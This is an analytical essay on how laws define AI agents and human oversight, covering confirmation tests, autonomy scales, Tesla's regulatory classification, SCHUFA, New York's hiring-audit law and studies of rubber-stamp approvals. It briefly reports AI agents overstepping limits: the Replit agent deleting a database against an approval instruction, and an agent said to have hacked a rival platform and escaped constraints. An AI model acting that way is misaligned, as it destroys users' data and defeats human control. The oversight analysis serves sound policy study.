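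Spending limits are harder to assess with this test. The result changes when the assistant first issues a refund without confirmation, but stays the same however often the shop raises the limit afterwards. A limit on each payment can also mislead an inspector, because an assistant that may pay up to €200 could send one customer five payments of €190 unless the shop also limits the total.

Review the next morning is not confirmation, because the payment has already gone out. That is the right way to decide scope, although the shop might reasonably face lighter duties if it could reverse mistakes. The one-day wait is more debatable. Under the architectural test, a refund that goes out because nobody objected is as autonomous as an instant one. According to PPC Land, however, the OECD's paper treats acting unless a human objects as less autonomous than acting with no human involved, though more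 autonomous than waiting for approval.

A user may also approve a plan before the agent begins, as Darous notes. Someone who approves "book a trip to Lisbon for under €900" has not seen the flight or the hotel's cancellation terms. The approval applies to a class of actions, much as the user of an autonomous weapon approves a type of target without knowing which object the weapon will hit. If one approval at the start counted as confirming every later call, almost no agent would be autonomous.

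How the developer builds the approval step also matters. In the Replit incident, the user had told the agent not to proceed without human approval, and it deleted the database anyway. An instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas a payment program that cannot run until a clerk presses a button does not depend on the model's compliance, provided the agent cannot change the program or press the button itself. Osmond and Jego recognise this difference when they criticise a proposal for agents that check their own compliance with treaties, yet elsewhere they describe an agent's behaviour as "strictly bounded" by its prompt, tool permissions and surrounding code. Reed and colleagues are more cautious, warning that an agent may escape constraints that hinder its goal. They cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* of an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself.

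The architectural test is better than "varying levels of autonomy" for deciding whether a law applies, because an inspector can check whether a system has the specified architecture. However, it is a poor guide to how heavy the duties should be. Lassiter and Bent instead study "agenticness" as a matter of degree in five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Researchers can use these dimensions to compare two systems, but a court would still need someone to decide how high a score makes a system an agent.

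### Who chooses the goal and who chooses the means

Reed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy that most official definitions treat as one. Goal autonomy is the freedom to decide what to achieve, and solution autonomy is the freedom to decide how to achieve it. In their view, only the human user has goal autonomy. The agent receives solution autonomy, which makes its actions hard to predict.

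Suppose the shop's manager tells an agent to close every complaint more than a week old, expecting it to write to the customers. The agent finds that refunding them all is quicker. The manager chose the goal but never considered mass refunds.

A regulator could use the distinction to organise an investigation. The shop set the goal, so it cannot disown the task by blaming the software. The regulator would then examine the means the shop had left open: which tools the agent could use, how much it could spend, whether it could recruit other agents, and which limits the software actually enforced. The shop could document all of this before the agent started work.

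Asking what means the agent had available also helps to decide what the shop should have foreseen. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for agents and machines usually depends on foreseeability, which is harder to establish when nobody can predict the steps an AI will take. The manager may not have foreseen mass refunds, but could have foreseen that an agent with unlimited access to the payment system might pay out too much. Asking about the available means is fairer to the shop than expecting it to predict each step, and gives it fewer excuses. The regulator may also need to question the model's developer, who may know of weaknesses that the shop does not.

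The distinction between goals and means would make a bad definition, because what counts as a goal depends on how broad the instruction is. An agent told to run a shop at a profit might decide to replace a supplier. That is a means to the manager's goal, but to the supplier it looks like a decision about the business's goals. When one agent delegates work to another, it also sets the second agent's goal. A European Commission report quoted by Osmond and Jego describes agentic AI as able to "set goals, plan, and execute tasks". If only humans set goals, as Reed and colleagues hold, that description, read literally, would cover no existing agent.

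### Whether the law needs a separate category

Technical definitions age quickly. Spain's data protection authority defines an AI agent as a system that "uses language models to achieve objectives", according to Darous, although engineers used the word "agent" for robots and simulated characters long before these models existed. Agents built on other technology would fall outside the Spanish definition. The California committee wanted wording that "focuses on what a system does, rather than how it does it". It also preferred to start with a broad definition, because legislators can narrow a broad term for a particular law more easily than they can widen a narrow one after other laws have adopted it. California's definition of AI had spread to 13 sections of the state's legal codes within eighteen months.

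This is a serious objection to writing the loop of model, text and tool call into a statute, but the confirmation test does not need those details. A legislature could refer to an AI system that acts on an outside system before a human has approved the action. That wording would still work if developers replaced language models with something else. Because it covers only AI systems, it would exclude a standing bank order or the shop's three-line refund script.

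The other argument against a new category is that existing laws already apply. All four DRCF regulators agree that agents fall within their regimes. A single retail assistant could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety and consumer law, and none of these depends on whether the assistant is an agent. Darous reaches a similar conclusion about EU law but expects that authorities will have to adapt how they apply it.

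That is a good reason not to write a whole new code for agents, but it does not help an official who has to find them. California's technology department could not have listed the state's agentic systems without deciding which ones to count, and a definition of AI that includes spreadsheet assistants and spam filters would have made the list useless. A broad definition would otherwise have done little harm, since SB 1106 did not use the term to impose new duties on private companies. If a legislature instead required a licence or an outside audit for every agent, companies would have reason to sue over each doubtful case, such as the spending limit or the one-day wait.

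## Levels of autonomy as legal categories: cars and software agents

A legislature that expects disputes over a single yes-or-no test can divide autonomy into levels and attach different duties to each. A machine may then improve for years within one level with no legal effect, until a small change moves it into another level and brings new duties. For the online shop's assistant, a simple scale might distinguish drafting, acting after confirmation, and acting alone. A regulator would then have two boundaries to watch, and would still have to decide which level a €200 limit or a one-day wait falls into. Companies would also have a reason to stay just below whichever boundary costs most to cross. Lawmakers have years of experience with such a scale for driving.

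### Six levels of driving automation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The table broadly follows the summary in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | No sustained steering or speed control | Drives |
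| 1. Driver assistance | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2. Partial automation | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road, ready to correct the car at any moment |
| 3. Conditional automation | Drives and watches the road under certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4. High automation | Drives under certain conditions, and stops safely if it cannot continue | Nothing while those conditions hold |
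| 5. Full automation | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bases its rules on the standard's term "dynamic driving task". Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which brought in the current rules in April 2026, this task includes everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the surroundings, reacting to objects and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Level 2 software performs only part of the task, however well it steers and brakes, because the human watches the surroundings. From Level 3 upwards, the software performs the whole task.

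The most legally important boundary is therefore the one between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver has to notice a lorry stopped in the lane ahead, even if the car has braked for every such lorry so far. At Level 3, the driver may be reading and has to act only when the car signals them to take over.

Under J3016, engineers assign a feature's level according to the manufacturer's design intent, meaning the role the manufacturer planned for the human, rather than by measurement. A manufacturer can therefore greatly improve its driver assistance and keep it at Level 2, as long as it still designs the feature for a driver who watches the road. For the same reason, the level is a poor guide to how capable a system is. A slow shuttle that circles a campus without a driver is at Level 4, while a Level 2 car may handle motorways and city junctions that the shuttle could not.

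This resembles the EU AI Act's reliance on intended purpose, and it is the opposite of the UN's capability wording for weapons.

### Tesla and the California permit

Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and motorways. Some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). It is still a Level 2 system, and the driver is responsible for the car at all times.

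California has had a law on autonomous vehicles since 2012. Its Vehicle Code, as set out in the California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, covers technology with "the capability to drive a vehicle" without a human's active control or monitoring, and refers to Levels 3 to 5. An older version on LegiScan excludes adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and other driver assistance. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* (2020) similarly excluded cars that could not drive themselves without "the constant control or active monitoring of a natural person".

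Customers' Teslas therefore fell outside the permit system. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the duties that came with a testing permit under the rules of 2018. A company had to:

- use trained test drivers with at least three years' driving experience, no more than one penalty point and no drink-driving offence in the past ten years;
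- report crashes to the DMV;
- report every year how many miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode, and each time the driver or the car had switched that mode off for safety reasons.

Tesla's customers supervised its software without having to meet these conditions, and the DMV received no such reports about them. Permit holders, by contrast, logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. A company testing driverless cars in California must also apply to modify its permit for quite small changes. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) lists, among others, new operating hours and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. Tesla could send its customers a much larger improvement without applying to the DMV.

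The DMV instead acted against Tesla's advertising. Tesla had marketed its driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021. Its website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV began proceedings against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences in November 2023, and a judge heard the case in July 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the judge found that Tesla's naming followed an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

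The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The agency put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

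The case corrected what Tesla told its customers but did not impose a permit holder's duties on the company. It may even have strengthened Tesla's position on classification. Tesla's cars need no permit because they cannot operate as autonomous vehicles, and the DMV argued this same point to show that the advertising was misleading. It repeated in February 2026 that the cars "cannot now" do so.

### What California changed in 2026

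The April 2026 rules define an autonomous vehicle as one that is "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5. To decide whether a car qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, reports from other regulators and the media, so a manufacturer's description of its system is only one piece of evidence.

The rules also state that a person monitoring a test vehicle does not affect whether it counts as autonomous. For example, an employee in a prototype robotaxi and the owner of a Tesla might both sit in the driver's seat and watch the road without touching anything. Only the robotaxi needs a permit, because the company is designing its software to work without the person.

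That difference becomes harder to defend if Tesla has the same goal. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Tesla was aiming for unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the second quarter of 2027. Owners would get it only by adding their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, which operates within limited areas. A lawyer for the state could argue that today's software is a step towards that product and already meets the words "designed with the goal of". Tesla could answer that it designed the current version for supervision, whatever it plans to release next year, and that the preceding sentence of the definition requires the car to be capable of driving without monitoring.

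The second argument seems stronger on the wording, although it gives the phrase about design goals little effect. In August 2026, four months after the DMV adopted the rules, TechSpot still described the system as Level 2.

Reclassifying customers' cars would have considerable consequences. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the duties now attached to the permits. The maker of an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase and prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speed and area of operation, and police can issue it a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

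Tesla had to change its terms again after Germany called its software's name misleading. Lambert (2026) reported in October, in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, that the company had renamed the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. In the US, Tesla still calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

### The federal crash-reporting order

The US government took a different approach in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. For Level 2, companies must report only the more serious crashes. The order applies if the software was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

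That half-minute matters because software often stops driving just before an impact. The California State Assembly paper describes a 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign no more than 2.5 seconds after its driving system shut down. If the order covered only software running at the moment of impact, a company could leave out crashes like this one.

*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, October 2026) describes the kind of Level 2 crash that the order is meant to reveal. A Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man, and Tesla reported in partly redacted data that its driver assistance was engaged. This gives investigators a reason to examine the software as well as the driver, though it does not establish whether the driver was watching the road.

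NHTSA could impose this duty on Level 2 cars without calling them autonomous. It made its order broad and required less of the lower tier, so Tesla gains less from staying at Level 2 under the federal order than it does in California.

Crash reports omit the occasions on which an alert driver prevented a crash. California also collected reports on switching off autonomous mode, but the DMV abolished them in April 2026. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they mixed cautious and routine interventions with dangerous failures and gave no "meaningful safety insights". Permit holders now report the times a test driver took over because of a system failure. This figure is more useful, but it is still unavailable for Level 2 cars in California.

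Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA is separately reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The passengers are not driving, so the complaint concerns only Tesla's conduct.

### Does the boundary invite under-classification?

Critics of the Level 2 boundary, among them the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, argue that it gives companies a reason to classify their systems too low. The level depends on what the manufacturer intends, and a manufacturer that intends a human to keep watching avoids the cost of permits, trained test drivers and reports. It could develop a driverless car on public roads for years while customers supervise it, and move the car up a level only when it tells them they may look away.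 The regulator would then have little record of how the software had behaved. Tesla's old website supports this argument, since it described a system designed to need "no action" from the person in the driver's seat, which sounds much more like Level 4 than Level 2.

Defenders of the boundary reply that the law should classify cars by the human's role, because a driver has to know whether to watch the road, and after a crash a court has to know who had that duty. Suppose the DMV moved a car to Level 3 because its software had become very good. Its owner might reasonably start reading at the wheel, although the manufacturer had never built the car to detect its own limits and alert the driver in time. Reading would be unsafe even if the system failed only once in 10,000 miles, because someone would still have to notice that failure.

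The reply is convincing about the car's Level 2 classification but does not justify the lack of reporting. A state could keep the car at Level 2, so that the driver must watch the road, and still require the manufacturer to report failures and major updates. The federal order already requires some of this reporting. California created the problem by using the same boundary to decide who must watch the road and which companies the DMV supervises closely.

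The level also does not indicate whether a driver who has used the software for 95% of their trips still watches as carefully as the manual requires.

### Scales for software agents

The driving levels have become a model for people who want to regulate AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies the agents that organisations build for themselves, cites J3016 as proof that regulation can be based on a scale. It takes its own levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

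Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without user involvement. Their five levels depend on the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same throughout, and one request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked.
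2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent edit a plan together and divide the work. The user can take over any part of it.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views, for example on which literature to explore. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it needs something like a password, or consent to a consequential step.
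5. **Observer.** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise influence it.

As with the driving levels, a better model does not move an agent up this scale. A highly capable agent ranks low if it has to consult its user before each action. An agent that can only use a calculator would rank high if it ran all day without supervision, though it could do little damage. Feng and colleagues therefore separate autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent can use.

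Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels more directly. Their scale runs from A.0, a system that can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, a system that performs all tasks without oversight. At A.2, the user must stay engaged and be ready to take control, like a driver at SAE Level 2. A system at A.3 does most tasks independently but needs the user's input for critical decisions, and one at A.4 does everything by itself in certain circumstances. They place Waymo's robotaxis at A.4.

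Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate the effect an agent can have on its environment, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. Their ratings show why a law should not rely on autonomy alone. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy rating (A.3) as the 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a web browser. But Claude rates higher for its effect on its environment, because it can act on other computer systems, while AlphaGo can affect only a game.

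Osmond and Jego, who reject the idea that autonomy comes in degrees, would presumably object to both scales.

### One coding agent, several levels

A coding agent might write software by itself and stop only to ask for a password or for consent to release a new version. It would fit level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver, but it seems closest to A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because a human still makes the critical decisions. On the driving scale, a Level 4 car needs no human within its operating conditions, while Feng's fourth level still involves one. A statute that imposed duties "from level 4" would therefore have to name the scale, and a reader who knew only the driving levels could easily misunderstand it.

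A fixed rating for the product is also misleading. Suppose a software company buys a coding agent that has five settings and can read and change files, run tests and release new versions to customers. The ratings in the table are approximate, particularly on the second scale.

| Setting | What the programmer does | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Writes the program, accepting or rejecting suggested lines | Level 1, operator | A.1 |
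| Share | Works on the same files and can take over any task | Level 2, collaborator | A.2 |
| Consult | Comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions | Level 3, consultant | A.3 |
| Approve | Confirms each release to customers | Level 4, approver | A.3 |
| Run alone | Reads the log and can shut the agent down | Level 5, observer | A.4 or A.5 |

The model and its tools are identical in every row. A team leader could move the agent from "consult" to "run alone" in a few seconds, and its developer might never know. Every change of setting changes the agent's level on the first scale. On the second, the step from "consult" to "approve" probably does not change the level, since a human makes the critical decision in both. The level for "run alone" depends on where the agent may work. An agent that runs alone only on a test copy of the program fits A.4, while one that does so everywhere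 is closer to A.5. Feng's levels do not include this distinction, which comes from the driving scale's use of operating conditions.

The level can even vary within one job. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a study of agents in public administration, describes a "checkpoint" as a fixed pause at which a human must approve, reject or correct the work. Adding a checkpoint moves that step towards the fourth level, and removing it moves the step towards the fifth. In one example, an agent prepares a complete case file and waits for an official's sign-off before writing to the record. Deleting the sign-off would be a small edit to the workflow, but it would change the level considerably. The coding agent could likewise be at the fifth level while it runs tests and at the fourth when it asks to release a new version.

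Safin and Balta use the same five roles as Feng and colleagues but let the observer intervene, whereas Feng and colleagues let the observer only switch the agent off. An agent whose user can pause and redirect it might therefore be at the top level under Safin and Balta's definition but not under the original one. A legislature that borrowed these roles would need to settle such details itself.

The level therefore belongs to a deployment rather than a product, where a deployment is a particular agent with particular settings in a particular place. The developer can state the highest level that the settings allow, and Feng and colleagues propose certificates of this kind, which a later section examines. Only the company using the agent knows which level it has chosen.

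A law could base duties on the agent's highest available setting or on its current one. If it used the highest available setting, an inspector could classify the agent without visiting a customer, as with the UN's capability wording for weapons. But a firm that confirmed every change would have the same duties as one that confirmed none. If the law used the current setting, careful firms would have lighter duties, but the regulator would need a reliable record of who changed the settings and when.

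Cars are beginning to raise the same problem. If Tesla carries out its plan for 2027, one car could need a watchful driver on the motorway and no driver inside a robotaxi zone. California's rules can accommodate this because they classify a car by its features and separately define "autonomous mode" as the time when the system is driving. Agents have many more settings than cars, and their users can change them more often. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour reassessing agents regularly for each deployment, but do not say how much an agent has to change before it counts as a different one.

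## When a human still approves but no longer decides

Even a complete record of an agent's settings would not show that a person was approving decisions without really making them. The online shop's clerk read each complaint in January but by June was confirming forty refunds at a time, so the assistant was deciding almost alone.

Any definition based on human intervention can count an approval as intervention even if the person gave it little thought. The ICRC's test, the UN's paragraph 25 and Osmond and Jego's confirmation test set no minimum for how much thought an approval requires. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Two laws on automated decisions, one in the EU and one in New York City, have had to deal with people who are formally involved but may have little influence on the result.

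### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" seems to make this rule easy for companies to avoid, because having a clerk confirm each decision involves a human, however little the clerk does.

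SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument. It calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When OQ asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions about contracts.

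The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this view in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. The judgment divides Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, so it met the second condition too. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. If a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is itself the decision, regardless of what a bank employee does afterwards.

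The Court was concerned that companies could otherwise get around the rule by dividing the work. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank could not explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. Under the judgment, Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

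This reasoning has a practical advantage because a regulator can compare scores with outcomes in the bank's files, without watching employees to find out how carefully they think. A regulator could make the same comparison for the fourth version of the imaginary CV tool, which ranks applicants and names the top five. If recruiters interviewed only those five in nearly every round, a lawyer could argue that the ranking was already the decision. Article 22 would then apply from the time recruiters stopped looking further down the list, one version before the tool began to reject people by itself.

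It is still unclear how the test applies in some cases. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result rests on a finding of fact about how banks use the scores, so another court with different facts could decide differently. "Almost all" also sets no numerical threshold. The argument about divided work is weaker when one company both calculates the score and makes the decision, because that company can explain both.

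### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it.

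The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) gave this phrase a narrow meaning. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things with its output, such as a score or ranking:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a human.

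Suppose an employer gives a CV tool's score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's own reading of the CV 35%, and references 25%. The law applies. If the employer swaps the first two figures, the law no longer applies, although the tool is the same and the recruiters may work exactly as before. *Null Compliance* similarly points out that two employers with identical software can differ in legal status because they describe their own processes differently.

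For the study, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

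The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have emailed applicants a notice, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. The sample also consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell graduates. When an employer decides for itself whether the law applies, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. The study's title refers to this problem.

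The employers' own answers are the best evidence that the definition matters. Of the 26 that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but applicants could not check. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool did not meet the definition.

Weak enforcement is a separate cause, which the New York State Comptroller documented in a December 2025 audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the DCWP. The DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. A narrow definition cannot explain that difference, because these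 companies had already published audits and the DCWP only needed to review them thoroughly.

Better enforcement would not fix the definition. Even an inspector with unlimited time could not act against an employer that gave the score slightly less weight than the recruiter's opinion. The two causes also reinforce each other. The DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and applicants seldom complain about a tool they don't know about. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reported that the DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

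Employers have a separate reason to stay silent, since an audit showing unequal results could help a rejected applicant sue. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results.

The DCWP told the state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations, which could reveal how recruiters actually use a score. But it declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about. By November 2026, the DCWP was enforcing the laws it oversees more aggressively in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

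The tests in both the GDPR and the New York law depend on how people use a tool, so both can in principle cover cases where a human approves but no longer decides. In the SCHUFA case a court established the facts about use, but in New York the employer normally does, and an employer whose recruiters have come to rely on the score has little reason to notice that they have stopped deciding.

### How programmers supervise a coding agent

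Developers of AI agents can measure some of this directly, because their software records each approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code at the time asked the user to approve each action.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then shortened somewhat.

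The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. The company takes this as a sign that the growth came partly from users becoming more trusting and more ambitious, and not only from better models. It also says existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. A regulator who examined only new releases would therefore have missed part of the growth, and could miss more in future.

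More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they still oversaw the agent, but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, though the interruptions are weaker evidence for it than they look. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

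The study also covers only one company's models. Most of its results on experience come from programmers, who can test the agent's work and often undo it, whereas a shop cannot interrupt a refund that has already gone out. The study compares new users with experienced ones, who may have differed from the start. It included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have preferred automatic approval regardless of experience.

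Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could examine only individual actions, and it used its own model to classify them. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the model sometimes classified actions as involving a human when they did not. The share was lower on complex tasks because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

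### What people miss when they approve

The usage data record how often people approve, but not how well they check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

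Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but those who saw it after 50 or more earlier requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The clerk may therefore take much less than six months to go from reading complaints to confirming them in batches.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated check to replace manual approval. In August 2026 it made that check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. This made the agent autonomous under Osmond and Jego's confirmation test for users who kept the default, because a human no longer confirmed each action. But if the experiment is a fair guide, manual approval had been catching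 only about one in seven dangerous commands.

### Targets approved in seconds

The most serious reports of hurried approval come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, about a program called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. One of the six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers he interviewed described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the article, the army had examined a sample of the program's results and found about 90% correct.

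The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Without records of who approved each target and how long each approval took, outsiders cannot establish which account is accurate. A 20-second final approval, even if confirmed, may be reasonable if other analysts have already studied the same person for days.

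If the officer's account is right, a human approved each strike but contributed very little to the choice. The ICRC's definition would still not cover such a program because the definition excludes decision-support systems. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* does name human over-reliance as a risk of these systems and says they should support human decisions "rather than impair or replace" them. A program that replaces the decision in practice has much the same effect as an autonomous weapon, but a human approval that may take seconds keeps it in a different legal category.

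### What a test of real intervention would examine

A stricter definition could count human intervention only if the person had a real chance to change the result. Reed and colleagues hold that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. An inspector could check these conditions at the shop, along with the clerk's record of refusals.

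| Condition | What the inspector would check | The clerk in June |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long each request is on screen, and how many one person handles in a day | Confirms forty refunds in a minute |
| Information | Whether the screen shows the evidence or only the machine's conclusion | Sees the amount and the customer's name, but has to open another program to read the complaint |
| Expertise | Whether the person could recognise a wrong answer | Has handled complaints for years |
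| Authority | Whether a refusal stops the action, and what it costs the person who refuses | Can stop a refund, but has to write a reason and falls behind the hourly target |
| Refusals | How often the person refuses, and in which cases | Has refused two refunds since January |

The clerk has the expertise and the formal authority, but the shop has made it slow and unrewarding to use them. A manager could fix most of this within a week by putting the complaint on the same screen and dropping the hourly target.

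Good conditions do not guarantee that people check what they approve. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could read the dangerous command and refuse it, but 86% approved it. An inspector who looked only at the screen, the training and the written powers would probably have passed them. The test should therefore include the record of refusals, even though a company can influence it, for example by telling staff to refuse a few harmless requests each week.

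Such a test would be an awkward way to decide which systems a law covers. The shop's software assistant could move in and out of scope as the clerk became tired, went on holiday or received a warning from the manager, without the provider knowing. The EU's draft guidelines avoid this difficulty by ignoring most approval steps when classifying a system as high-risk. The test is better suited to rules for the company that uses a system than to rules for the company that makes it, because the maker cannot observe the other company's staff.

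That company may not want to monitor its approvals closely. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can later use against the firm, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. A shop that times its clerk's approvals, for example, records how fast they have become. It will probably keep that record only if a law, an insurer or a large customer requires it.

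### When the machine is usually right

A human who rarely refuses may still be deciding. If the assistant proposes the correct refund 99 times in 100, a conscientious clerk will approve almost everything. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to act, and Anthropic accepts that most of these are probably safe and routine. A regulator who treated every high approval rate as a sign of neglect would penalise companies for buying reliable software.

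To tell the two explanations apart, an inspector needs to know what share of the machine's mistakes the human catches. Suppose the clerk handles 1,000 proposed refunds and refuses 10. A second person then examines all 1,000 without seeing the assistant's proposals or the clerk's answers. If this person finds 10 mistakes, and they are the 10 the clerk refused, the clerk is checking well. If the second person finds 60 mistakes and the clerk refused only 5 of them, the clerk missed 55 and also refused 5 correct refunds. The refusal rate is 1% in both cases, but the clerk caught every mistake in the first and about 8% in the second.

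Planting mistakes, as in Anthropic's experiment, takes less work to produce the same figure. It is especially useful when real mistakes are rare, because a reviewer might otherwise have to re-examine tens of thousands of refunds to find a handful. The planted mistakes have to resemble ones the machine might make, or the clerk may catch them for the wrong reason.

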